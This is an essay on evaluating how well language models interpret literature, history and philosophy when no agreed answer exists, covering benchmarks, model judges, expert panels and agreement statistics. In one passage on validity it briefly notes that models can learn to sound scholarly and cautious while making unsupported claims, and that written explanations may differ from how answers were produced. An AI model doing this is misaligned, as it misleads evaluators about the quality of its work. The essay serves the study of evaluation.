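# Measuring how well AI models interpret literature, history and philosophy when no answer is agreed to be correct

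## What is being measured when there is no answer key?

Researchers usually test a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, by comparing its responses with accepted correct answers, called ground truth. Arithmetic, computer code and questions of plain fact have ground truth, but much scholarship in literature, history and philosophy does not. It asks interpretive questions, such as what a novel means, why a group of people acted as they did, or whether an argument succeeds, and competent scholars who have seen the same evidence may answer them differently. To test how well a model handles these questions, researchers have to use a substitute for an answer key and work out what that substitute measures.

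Henry James's novella *The Turn of the Screw* (1898) is a convenient example. A governess takes charge of two orphaned children, Miles and Flora, at a remote country house, and begins to see a strange man and woman about the grounds. She decides that they are the ghosts of a former valet, Peter Quint, and her predecessor, Miss Jessel, and that they have come for the children. Almost everything the reader learns comes from her written account. Most early reviewers took the book for a simple and brilliant ghost story. In 1934 the critic Edmund Wilson argued that the ghosts were the hallucinations of a sexually repressed woman, an idea that Edna Kenton had published before him, and critics argued over it for decades. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* still uses whether the ghosts exist as an example of an ambiguity that readers want resolved.

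### Four layers of an interpretation

Consider a short answer of the kind that a student or a model might write:

> The governess imagines the ghosts, and the novella is a study of how her mind frightens itself. Mrs. Grose, the housekeeper, has seen "not the shadow of a shadow" of them, and when the governess insists that Flora saw Miss Jessel across the lake, she admits that the child has told her "not a word". James knew the psychical research of his day, in which his brother William took part, so he knew how a nervous witness can talk herself into seeing a ghost.

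This paragraph contains quotations, contextual facts, inferences from evidence, and an overall reading. A checker with the book can verify the quotations in minutes. Both phrases appear in it, though the words about the shadow are the governess's report of what Mrs. Grose saw, and a careful checker would want the answer to mention that. The checker also needs the right edition, since James made many small wording changes when he revised the novella ten years later.

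Facts about context take longer to check, but the work is similar. William James did investigate reports of the supernatural, and Henry James mentioned such research in the preface to his revised edition. If the answer had added that Henry James believed in ghosts, a checker could have marked the claim as unsupported, because nobody knows whether he did.

The dispute starts with the inferences. Mrs. Grose's failure to see anything counts against the ghosts only if everybody could see a ghost at the house. Wilson's opponents also had strong evidence. The governess describes the man at the window, with his red hair and borrowed clothes, and Mrs. Grose recognises him as Quint, though the governess had not known that Quint existed. This led Wilson to withdraw his thesis for a time. In a later revision he answered that Mrs. Grose had already let slip that there had been another man about the place.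 So critics can give one another reasons for or against an inference, and the reasons sometimes change their minds. The inference from psychical research is weaker because it can support either reading. Quint and Miss Jessel look more like the apparitions in the researchers' reports than like the chained spectres of Gothic fiction, which could equally suggest that James wanted his readers to take them for real.

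Critics have persuaded one another least about the overall reading of James's novella, which they can dispute even when they agree about every quotation and date. Robert Heilman read it as an allegory of good and evil in which the ghosts are active agents. From the 1970s many critics came to think that the uncertainty about whether the ghosts are real was itself the point, and one study of James's revisions to two paragraphs concluded that he was trying to keep both readings open.

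Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) propose a roughly similar way to evaluate models in *From annotation to reasoning*. Literary scholars would judge three things about a response separately: whether it contains errors such as invented evidence, how well it connects accurate evidence to its reading, and how plausible the reading is. This depends on scholars being able to reject an interpretation and still recognise that it is well supported. Hershcovich and his co-authors think this is familiar from literary practice, but they concede that its reliability for evaluating models needs empirical testing.

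### The same testimony and two histories

In history, the facts are harder to separate from the interpretation. On 13 July 1942 the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, most of them middle-aged reservists from northern Germany, shot between 1,300 and 1,500 Jews outside the Polish village of Józefów. It was the first of the battalion's many killings. West German investigators interrogated former members in the 1960s. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) and Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) both rely on the transcripts. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) sets out the dispute that followed.

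Browning and Goldhagen agree that ordinary Germans took part in the murders in large numbers and with a high degree of willingness, but they disagree about motive. Goldhagen holds that the men killed because they shared a murderous antisemitism that was normal in German culture, and he points to testimony that so many volunteered for the firing squads that officers had to leave some behind. Browning thinks antisemitism was only part of the explanation, and he adds conformity, wartime loyalty and the pressures of dictatorship. They can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some of the men said they had feared looking like cowards. Goldhagen argues that men who feared being called cowards, but not being called friends of the Jews, must have agreed that the killing was just. Browning replies that this assumes the men were thinking about their victims at all, when their testimony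 suggests they were thinking about themselves.

Goldhagen and Browning also disagree about what counts as evidence. Goldhagen excluded any statement in which a perpetrator excused himself, unless another source confirmed it, arguing that nobody would write a history of crime from what criminals tell the police. Browning would admit some of these statements with caution. His example is a policeman who at first remembered almost nothing, then came back uninvited two days later and described missing a victim on purpose, running into the woods and vomiting. Goldhagen's rule excludes this account, along with much of the evidence that anyone was reluctant. Browning had said in 1990 that any two historians who worked through these interrogations would come away with different "facts", apart from a small common core. This is awkward for anyone writing a test, because including the men's reluctance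 among the established facts in the answer key favours Browning, while omitting it favours Goldhagen.

A grader can still judge how well a claim in this dispute is supported without settling the dispute. The battalion included fourteen young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German culture, and Browning treats them as something like a controlled experiment. One German witness said they were present at every action. Two of them later published memoirs that record each small act of dissent but never mention Jews, and Browning infers from this omission that they killed as their comrades did. Even a reader who shares his view of the perpetrators might well find this argument weak.

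Philosophers disagree in the same way about texts that have been in print for centuries. Immanuel Kant distinguished things as they appear to us from things as they are in themselves. Some scholars think he meant two sets of objects, and others think he meant one set considered in two ways. Of about 720 philosophers who answered this question in a 2020 survey of their profession, 45% accepted or leaned towards one world and 35% towards two. Philosophers also disagree about thought experiments, such as whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. In the same survey, 35% said yes and 40% said no. All the facts are stipulated in this case, so they disagree only about the inferences and the conclusion. Of those who answered a further question, 70% thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. These percentages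 are rough because fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey.

### Can one reading be correct?

A test of interpretation should reward different things depending on whether interpretive questions have correct answers. E. D. Hirsch, in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), argued that they do, because a text means what its author meant by it. He distinguished this meaning from a text's significance, which is its bearing on something else, such as the concerns of later readers. On this view, a feminist essay on the governess could add to the novella's significance without changing its meaning. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* quotes Hirsch's view that critics can test conflicting interpretations against the evidence until "objective conclusions can be reached", and objects that this models the interpreter on a laboratory scientist. But Hirsch considered an interpretation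 valid if it was the most probable one on the existing evidence, and accepted that it might turn out to be mistaken.

If Hirsch is right, an answer key exists in principle, though nobody has it, and a model can be wrong about the ghosts much as it can be wrong about a date. A tester should then reward the most likely reading, and probably also a sensible degree of confidence in it. But if James meant to leave the matter open, the two famous readings, that the ghosts are real and that the governess imagines them, are both incorrect, and a test that offered only those two would have no correct option.

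Researchers may settle on a correct answer too soon. In *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, Celli and Spathoulas (2025) asked language models and students to label decades of history with the phases of a theoretical cycle, such as "growth" and "crisis". For China in the 1960s, the decade in which the Cultural Revolution began, they treated "growth" as the unbiased answer because, under the theory, a new culture was creating social cohesion. They counted "crisis" as Eurocentric bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, both now old models, answered "growth", while Gemini 1.5 Flash and all three students answered "crisis". Yet the description they worked from mentioned chaos, economic decline and millions of people purged or persecuted, and it is hard to see why a student who reads that as a crisis must be biased. The instructions also required growth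 to follow any decade of crisis, so a model that had labelled the 1950s a crisis would have had to choose "growth" for the 1960s regardless of the evidence. The test therefore at least partly rewards applying one theory's rules.

Stanley Fish held that readers set the standard for interpretation. Goldman's *Artistic interpretation* (1998) summarises the thesis of Fish's *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980) as the claim that communities of critics produce texts, which do not exist without them. Members of such a community share conventions about what counts as evidence and what makes a reading good, so they would not accept every reading. But a score would then measure how well a model meets the standards of a particular community, which the tester would have to name. The sample answer above would have puzzled most reviewers in 1898 and pleased a Freudian critic in the 1940s. By the 1980s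 many critics had stopped asking whether the ghosts were real, and they might have said that the answer addressed the wrong question. Hershcovich and colleagues accept that communities shape professional judgement, but warn that a community's conventions can exclude voices and make its assumptions look natural. They would let people challenge the marking criteria as well as the model's answers.

Pluralists hold that a work can support several acceptable readings and still rule others out. Hershcovich and his co-authors cite Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", whose narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. One reader may connect the image with her approaching death, while another may enjoy the comedy of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Both readings can be right, provided they fit the details of the story.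 The philosopher Robert Stecker has similarly argued that a question about a work can have a single comprehensive answer even though many perspectives on it are equally good. Aesthetics Today's *Can there be a single, comprehensive, correct interpretation of an artwork?* (2013) rejects that combination. Stecker's idea works better for Blixen's old woman than for James's governess, because the ghosts cannot both exist and not exist.

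Pluralism means that testers can't rely on a closed list of approved readings. A model may offer a reading that nobody anticipated, and the judge must then check it against the text. Some answers are wrong on any view. In *The Turn of the Screw*, Miles dies in the governess's arms on the last page, so a reading in which he grows up happily at the house is wrong whether or not the ghosts are real.

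### Contested questions, costly questions and two kinds of good measurement

Some questions lack an answer key only because nobody has done the work of making one. Someone could count the words that James changed in his revision, though it would be tedious. But informed critics disagree about what he hoped to achieve by the changes, and they have no agreed method for settling the matter. Similarly, a historian could read through the interrogations and count the men who claimed to have refused to shoot, but the count would not explain why the others fired. Other questions lack a key because the evidence is lost. Browning does not know what became of one company of policemen whom a Jewish survivor remembered with some warmth, and this would remain unknown even if nobody disagreed about it.

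If a question is hard to answer only because it takes time and money, an experimenter can obtain the answer, hide it from the judges, and see how often they get it right. Contested questions can't be tested this way because they have no agreed answer.

The experimenter can still ask whether a measurement is reliable, that is, how far it gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Reliability does not guarantee validity, which is how far the measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. Examiners who had all learned Wilson's account of the governess would mark essays very consistently, but they might all mark down a good essay arguing that the ghosts are real. In the five-phase version of the history experiment, Celli and Spathoulas found that three models agreed with one another more than three students with no expertise in the subject did, scoring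 0.33 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is some evidence that the models' labels are repeatable, but little evidence that they are good history.

Low reliability is harder to interpret here than in most kinds of measurement, where disagreement between raters is a sign that something has gone wrong. Experts who disagree about an interpretation may have been careless or understood the instructions differently, but they may also hold different, defensible views. In that case, training them to agree would remove part of what the procedure was meant to record.

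Validity can also fail in less obvious ways. A model can respond to a famous work by repeating criticism from its training data, so *The Turn of the Screw*, which has more than a century of commentary, is a rather poor test of interpretation. Hershcovich and colleagues recommend less familiar works for this reason. They also point out that a rigid answer template can reward compliance and length, and that a model can learn to sound cautious in a scholarly way while still making unsupported claims. Even a good written explanation may differ from the computation that produced the answer, so a score for the written interpretation measures only the writing and the argument.

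### Five substitutes, and the problem of oversight

Researchers have five main substitutes for an answer key. They can mark answers against a reference answer written by an expert, which in effect means trusting one scholar's reading. They can ask a panel to judge the same items independently and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how closely the judgments match. They can collect pairwise preferences, in which a judge picks the better of two answers without scoring either. This is easier for the judge, who may nevertheless simply prefer the better prose. They can write a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. A rubric can direct attention to the quotations and inferences, but somebody must choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Or they can check consistency, for example whether a model gives the same reading when the question is reworded.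 This requires no expert, but a model can be consistently wrong. With any of these methods, researchers may also use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person.

The same difficulty arises in scalable oversight, methods by which people, often with AI help, supervise AI work that they could not reliably evaluate alone. To decide responsibly whether to accept a model's work, a supervisor needs a trustworthy judgement of its quality. When checking the work is possible but takes a lot of effort, the supervisor can audit a sample to learn how often such judgements were right. When the question is contested, the supervisor can still find false quotations and wrong dates this way, but has no correct conclusion to compare the rest against.

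## Can a reference answer or a multiple-choice key stand in for the truth?

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to mark, because a computer only has to compare the model's choice with the key. To test interpretation this way, somebody has to choose the correct reading in advance and write worse ones as the other options. With a reference answer, the model can write freely, but a judge has to decide how well its response matches the reference. In both formats, the score depends on whose reading became the standard and how the test treats answers that differ from it.

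### Close reading with four options

In close reading, a student explains how the wording of a short passage produces its meaning. In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) turned the exams of a university course, an introduction to classical literature, into 1,331 multiple-choice questions about close reading. They began with 49 essays by students, most of them in their first year, and left out those the instructor had marked below 80%. OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted the claims in each essay, which became the correct answers. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote three wrong options for 1,178 of the questions.

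The course divided close reading into six steps: paraphrase, observe, contextualise, analyse, argue and reflect. The benchmark, a standard set of test questions, covers observing, contextualising and analysing. Observing means finding a stylistic feature, such as a metaphor, and explaining its purpose. Contextualising means choosing the historical, cultural or biographical background that matters most to the passage, and analysing means connecting that background to a feature. Students did not have time in the exams to argue for a reading of their own, so the benchmark does not test that step either.

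One item uses a passage from Euripides' *Medea*. King Creon has come to banish Medea, and she assures him that she could not hurt a king, then asks, "how did you ever hurt me?" The model has to name the rhetorical device, identify its parts, and choose the best description of its purpose and its effect on the reader. Most people would agree that this is a rhetorical question, but its purpose is harder to determine. Medea wants to calm Creon so that he will let her stay, while an audience that knows the myth hears a threat, because she will soon cause his death and his daughter's. A good student essay could have made either point. The key would contain whichever one the student made, and the item would be fair only if the other did not appear among the wrong options. To guard against this problem, Sui and colleagues asked the instructor to confirm that every correct answer left room for three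 less reasonable ones, but this did not guarantee that o1-preview would write them.

The 19 models in the study, all now old, scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, where guessing would give about 25%. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored highest. Three humanities doctoral students, who answered a subset of the questions, averaged 65.6%. Sui and colleagues report that experienced readers did better than the models on 10 of the 11 kinds of question, but for each kind they compare the best of the three students with the best model. The students' average was higher than Phi-4's score on only four kinds.

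The strangest results are on questions that ask which stylistic feature matters most to a passage. The reader from English literature got 75% of these right and the two from Classics got none, when guessing would have given 38%. Sui and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to the small number of questions each reader answered or to the readers' different training. But the key for these questions was a first-year student's opinion, so it seems at least as likely that the two classicists thought another feature mattered more. Sui and colleagues also warn that a language model may more easily recognise wrong options that another language model wrote. If so, the format overstates how well the models do compared with people.

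### Coded facts and marked answers in history

Historians can avoid opinions about significance by asking only whether something existed. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues used Seshat, a databank in which researchers have coded 36,000 facts about some 600 past societies. They turned the facts into questions with four options: present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is sparse or missing but indirect evidence suggests presence or absence. One item asks whether people in Bronze Age Latium, the region around Rome, had shields. The keyed answer is "present", because archaeologists have found weapons, statuettes and "double shields" in men's graves. In tests run in August 2024, GPT-4-Turbo scored 46.0%, the highest of seven models, compared with 25% expected from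 guessing.

Even questions of this kind can depend on interpretation. Another item asks whether mutilation was part of cults and rituals in Japan between 1568 and 1603. The key again says "present", and the evidence is a mound near the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi's Great Buddha, containing ears his forces had taken from Korean and Chinese soldiers. Frog in Well's *Want to AI proof your degree?* (2026), a post on a history blog, argues that this answer is wrong if the question is about religious ritual. The ears were war trophies, and connecting a mound near a temple to a rite requires an argument. So a model may answer "absent" even with full information about the mound, because it classifies the mound differently. The databank records that some matters are contested, but none of the four answer options does. Experts had also reviewed only 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, although Hauser and colleagues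 expect review to change fewer than 5% of the rest.

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduces HistBench, a later benchmark that tests more than coded facts. Its 414 questions cover 29 languages and range from finding a fact in a primary source to interpreting manuscripts and images. GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly. An agent built on the same model, with tools for reading scanned text, translating and searching archives, got 28.5% on its first attempt. Some of GPT-4o's failures must therefore have come from trouble finding or reading the sources, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these from failures to interpret them.

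*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on written answers instead of fixed options. Its benchmark, ProHist-Bench, has 400 questions about the examinations that Chinese dynasties used for some 1,300 years to select officials. Historians wrote the reference answers from 125 sources and broke them down into 10,891 criteria, about 27 for each question. A model then judges whether an answer meets each criterion. A correct definition earns 2 points, a fact 3, and a conclusion supported by evidence 4, while misunderstanding a central term loses 5. The score is the net points as a percentage of the points available, with a minimum of zero.

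For example, the historians wanted answers about the *huishi*, or metropolitan examination, to explain that this name became standard only under the Ming and Qing dynasties. Some models instead equated it with an earlier examination of the Tang and Song, giving a plausible general account with the wrong chronology. A multiple-choice question would have caught this mistake only if its writer had anticipated it.

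On the questions that ask for history rather than an imitation examination essay, the best of 18 models scored 28.1%. Telling the leading models to answer as a professional historian raised their scores to about 34%. Gao and colleagues also tested around 20 history professors and doctoral students, who averaged 29.3% from memory and 60.7% with access to sources. The score with sources is surprisingly low. The historians may have lacked time or specialist knowledge, but the criteria may also include points that a competent historian would reasonably leave out. If so, models also lost some marks for leaving out such points.

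The 400 questions also leave out much of what makes history interpretive. Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were "overly subjective, or highly contested", because they could not write stable criteria for them. This makes the marking more consistent, but it would probably exclude a question such as why the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 killed. Only 97 criteria, fewer than 1%, concern how well an answer brings together different scholars' views. Models did worst on these, and most met between 2% and 12% of them. But 97 criteria about Chinese examinations cannot show whether models are weak at this in general.

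The study also tried scoring answers without a judge. It used BERTScore, a program that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare each answer with the historians' reference. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 72.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 72.5, but on the historians' criteria they scored 2.7% and 28.1%. An answer on the right subject in the right style evidently resembles the reference even if it is poor, so a person or a model has to read the answer to judge its quality.

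Reference material can also contain errors. One ProHist-Bench question asks for an essay by a candidate in the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor, which the paper gives as 1749 instead of 1781. The error may appear only in the English version of the question, but a model would lose 3 points for a date conversion error this large.

### Is answering exam questions doing history?

Frog in a Well makes a more basic objection to both history benchmarks: answering exam questions is only an easily marked proxy for doing history. Historians spend much of their time working out which sources could answer a question, and change the question when none can. Nobody could publish a definition of an examination term or put it in a dissertation. The post compares the ProHist-Bench questions to an undergraduate exam by "a rather dull teacher". It also points out that the imperial examiners had the same difficulty.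 They wanted officials with good character and a knowledge of the classics but tested for them with an essay in a rigid format, so an industry grew up to supply candidates with model essays.

The post wrongly describes the 125 sources as material that the researchers fed to the models, when historians used them to write the answers. This mistake doesn't undermine the post's main objection, and one of the benchmark's own results fits that objection rather well. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 87.1% on writing an essay in the old format, with rules about structure and a ban on using an emperor's name, but no model came near that score on the questions about history.

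Gao and colleagues defend their choice of subject by arguing that research on the examinations uses much the same methods as research on other history. That may be true, but they have not shown that models with higher scores do better research. Exams are reasonable evidence of understanding in human students because, as the post concedes, the easiest way to sound as if one has read a book may be to read it. The inference is weaker for a language model, which may have been trained on many summaries of the book. Failure is more informative than success, since a model that confuses the institutions of two dynasties is not ready to write their history unsupervised.

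### Marking against an ideal answer

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to literary interpretation. It contains 236 open-ended questions from seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars, who also wrote an ideal answer to each question. Most of the questions are about language or logic, and only 41 are labelled as literary analysis. Seventeen models answered every question, and six of the scholars marked the answers 0, 1 or 2. A 2 meant a satisfactory analysis with all the required points, and a 1 meant a substantial one that was incomplete or partly wrong. The markers considered how fully each response covered the ideal answer and whether it was accurate and relevant.

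The assessors' instructions allowed for different wording and stated that literary questions can have several reasonable interpretations. But for such questions, the assessors still had to judge whether the response made the points the question's author considered necessary. A model could therefore offer a good reading and lose marks for leaving out the author's points.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available marks, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. Across all 17 models, the average was 35.1% on literary analysis and 48.1% on propositional logic. The 35.1% average understates the level of the best systems because it includes several small models and two base models. The base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in answering questions, scored below 3% on the whole benchmark.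 Foster and colleagues also recorded marks for the separate skills that each question tested. In the broader group of questions about texts, the three leading companies' models earned full credit for 52.5% of these skills, compared with 27.4% for the openly available models with further training.

For a second run, Qwen3 14B, an Alibaba model, reworded each of 222 questions up to ten times. The 17 models answered these versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3 14B graded the responses using the ideal answers and scoring instructions that the human assessors had used. Sol marked each criterion separately, and its marks on literary analysis were 83.7% for relevance but only 27.6% for coverage, meaning that the responses were on topic but left out most of the ideal answer.

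The answers may have missed the point or made a different one. Sol's mark for accuracy, 36.9%, suggests that many were wrong. But Sol was given the ideal answer when it judged accuracy, so it could have marked a rival reading as an error. Four of the benchmark's questions show how hard it is to distinguish wrong answers from rival readings using the averages alone.

| LALA question | Human assessors | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3 14B |
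|---|---|---|---|
| Othello's "Excellent wretch" speech | 29.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| The word "honest" in *Othello* | 29.4% | 20.6% | 34.7% |
| Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot's reply | 0% | 0.6% | 28.5% |
| "Drop the lore man" | 11.8% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

These are average marks across the 17 models. The human assessors marked answers to the original questions, and the two model judges marked answers to the rewordings.

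### A poor reading or a different one?

The first question is how Othello's speech about his wife Desdemona, "when I love thee not / Chaos is come again," demonstrates his jealous suspicions. The ideal answer rejects the premise because Othello has no suspicions yet. It reads the speech as an expression of total and unambiguous love, citing Samuel Johnson's note that "wretch," which Othello calls Desdemona, was then a term of the softest tenderness. A model that accepts the premise and explains Othello's jealousy deserves a low mark, and anyone can confirm this from the play, where Iago's long campaign to make him jealous gets going only after this speech.

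But the word "unambiguous" is itself an interpretation. Shortly before the speech, Othello hears Iago remark, "Ha! I like not that", as Cassio leaves Desdemona. Othello then imagines the end of his love while declaring it. A critic could reasonably hear some foreboding in this. An answer that corrected the false premise, explained "wretch" and then found the speech uneasy would be at least as good as the ideal answer, but would contradict one of its points. The average of 29.4% does not show whether any model wrote such an answer or whether most accepted the false premise.

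The second question is probably a trap too. It asks how the meaning of "honest" is "resolved into unambiguous praise of the tragic hero", but in *Othello* the word is applied mostly to Iago, who is lying. A good reader would therefore reject the question's premise. The assessor has to know this, and the model has to do it even if it was trained to be helpful.

The Hamlet question looks like a stronger case of poor reading. It presents his famous soliloquy in the style of an AI chatbot, and a good answer explains how the change of style alters the meaning and creates a parody. The human assessors gave all 17 models 0, and it is unlikely that every model had found a defensible alternative. But the models may have misunderstood the task rather than the passage. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage for a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice, which is a bad answer but weak evidence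 of whether Sol can interpret *Hamlet*.

In a short dialogue, one speaker announces a ton of backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." According to the ideal answer, the reply could mean either "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and full marks require both meanings. DeepSeek R1 chose the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the first, mentioning the second but dismissing it. Foster and colleagues count both responses as failures to respect the ambiguity, and they fairly object that the models also attributed moods to the speaker without evidence. But in current slang, to drop lore usually means to share it. If interpreters should look for the most probable meaning, as E. D. Hirsch thought, Gemini's response was reasonable. The marking is based on the assumption that both meanings remain open, so a model that weighs them and prefers one loses marks.

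A second assessor could have helped with all of these cases, because disagreement between two scholars would have shown where the mark depended on the marker. LALA has 4,012 answers (17 models on 236 questions) and 4,012 human scores, and Foster and colleagues confirm that each answer received only one score. They therefore could not measure agreement between human assessors. The assessors could also see which model had written each answer. Roughly 50 of the ideal answers were only examples of what a correct response might look like, so assessors had to judge the models' responses to those questions against the question itself.

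### The same ranking from different marks

Foster and colleagues have evidence that their ranking of the models is stable. Human assessors and Sol ranked the 17 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. Thirteen models had the same place in both rankings, and no model's place differed by more than two. Without the two very weak base models, the correlation is still 0.982. The assessors and Sol agreed less on the marks for each model on each question, where the correlation was 0.619. About a fifth of these pairs of marks differed by at least one point on the scale from 0 to 2.

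The two results are compatible because a ranking averages over 222 questions. If Sol is much harsher than the human assessor on one question, every model loses marks and the order stays the same. On one literary question, the human assessor's marks averaged 88.2% and Sol's averaged 2.1%. Such a gap hardly affects the ranking, especially when scores run from 2.5% to 72.3%, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether a particular answer was good.

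However, the human assessors and Sol never marked the same answers, so 0.619 mixes differences between judges with differences between responses and doesn't measure how often Sol misjudges an answer. The rewording also sometimes changed the task. One original question contained a passage by Kant with the word "genome" inserted, and the ideal answer required the model to notice the anachronism. A reworded version added a question about what makes something a natural purpose, which directs attention to Kant's theory and away from the inserted word, so a good answer to the new question could fail against the old key.

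Sol and Qwen can be compared more cleanly because they marked identical answers. They gave the same mark to 66.5% of them, but their worst disagreements could greatly change a model's rank. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, came second according to Qwen and eleventh according to both Sol and the human assessors. One question describes a joke in which Jane asks Rob where he got "this number", meaning a gardener's telephone number, and he answers that he found it in a vintage shop, meaning his shirt. GPT-OSS wrongly explained that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given her the track number of a song about a gardener. Qwen gave this explanation full marks and wrote that it covered the ideal answer, while Sol gave it 0. A correct reference answer therefore does little to prevent marking errors if the judge cannot tell whether a response matches it, a problem that is also relevant to the wider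 use of model judges.

Foster and colleagues argue that the stable ranking answers the worry that literary marking depends on the assessor's preferences. It does so only in part, because Sol and the human assessors worked from the same ideal answers, and any preferences in those answers affected both sets of marks. If it was wrong to call the speech in the *Othello* question unambiguous, a human and a model that both followed the key would penalise the same good answer, and their agreement would count as evidence that the marking was sound.

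## How far do experts agree about interpretations, and what does their agreement show?

A panel of experts who mark the same answers separately can show how much a mark depends on the marker. Close agreement suggests that the experts are responding to something in the answers, but that may be confident prose rather than quality.

### How to build a panel

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out a well-known method for research on creativity, the Consensual Assessment Technique. People with experience in a field rate a set of products, such as collages or poems. They work alone, and the experimenter does not train them to agree or tell them what "creative" means. They compare the products with one another instead of with an ideal, and each judge sees them in a different random order so that fatigue does not always count against the same ones. The judges also rate technical skill and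 other qualities, which helps the experimenter check that they did not simply call the neatest work the most creative. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites Amabile's work as evidence that expert readers agree closely when they rank creative prose and poetry.

Amabile defined a creative product as one that suitable judges independently agree is creative. That definition is not useful for interpretation, because critics could all admire an essay on *The Turn of the Screw* and then discover that its author had invented the main quotation. Her rules for running a panel are still useful for interpretation.

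Researchers have to decide who counts as an expert. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) devised tests of short stories for *Art or Artifice?* and consulted only people who had formal training in creative writing, had published with traditional publishers, or taught fiction at a university. These requirements are sensible for judging stories, but a novelist may not know whether a reading of Henry James fits the text, and a good critic of James may know little about Kant. A panel on interpretation needs people who know the particular text or period, and in a small specialism many of them will have studied together.

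Ideally, judges would not know who or what wrote an answer. The assessors for the LALA benchmark could see each model's name, which may have affected their marks. The Marc Sanders Foundation will be stricter in 2027, when it offers a one-off prize for philosophy of mind essays, which can be written with help from AI. Entrants must remove anything that would reveal who they are, whether a model helped them or which model it was (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*).

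There is an argument against hiding this information. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that expert human authorship is evidence that a view is worth thinking about, even if a model could produce exactly the same text. This seems right for a busy reader choosing what to read. But relying on authorship would be circular in a test of whether models write good philosophy, because the judges would be marking the models partly on their existing opinion of models.

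Judges' standards can change even when they don't know who wrote an answer. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised philosophical responses and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also drew a sharper boundary around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have unfairly changed their criteria as AI came to meet them, or learned that a well-organised answer is weaker evidence of thought than they had supposed. In either case, a score from the first year may not mean the same as a score from the third. Researchers who want to compare models over time should therefore ask the panel to re-mark some old answers alongside the new ones.

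The judges should also record their scores before they talk to one another. If they talk first, a senior or confident judge may persuade the rest, and their agreement will reflect little more than one person's opinion. Discussion afterwards leaves the original scores intact and can reveal that somebody missed a line.

A panel of philosophers is due to judge essays in the first AI Philosophy Competition, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised at the National University of Singapore. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the organisers want to gauge what AI can do in philosophy in a way that philosophers can see for themselves. Entrants could submit up to three essays, written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, lists twelve judges, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, with more to come.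 Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the judges' decisions are not yet known because the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

We will probably learn more from the results about the best work a person can get from a model than about a model's usual work, because an entrant could generate hundreds of essays and send in three. The judges also know that AI wrote most of every essay, and the competition has no human essays for comparison. Most of the judges named so far work in analytic philosophy, so their agreement would be better evidence about an essay on personal identity than about one on Heidegger. To calculate how far the judges agreed, other researchers would need the organisers to publish each judge's scores, not just a list of winners.

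### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters match. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers label 100 passages as ironic or not ironic, and agree on 85. They both call 80 ironic and 5 not ironic. Of the remaining 15, the first reader alone calls 8 ironic and the second reader alone calls the other 7 ironic.

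The first reader has used the label "ironic" 88 times and the second has used it 87 times. If they had used it this often but at random, they would both have said "ironic" for 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, of the passages, and both said "not ironic" for 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%. So they would have agreed on about 78% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

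κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

Now suppose that the readers agree that 43 passages are ironic and 42 are not, and again disagree about the other 15, with one reader alone calling 8 of them ironic and the other alone calling 7 ironic. Chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.70. Both pairs of readers disagreed about 15 passages, but in the first case they agreed on only 5 of the 20 passages that at least one of them called not ironic. There is little evidence that they can recognise a passage without irony, and the low kappa reflects this.

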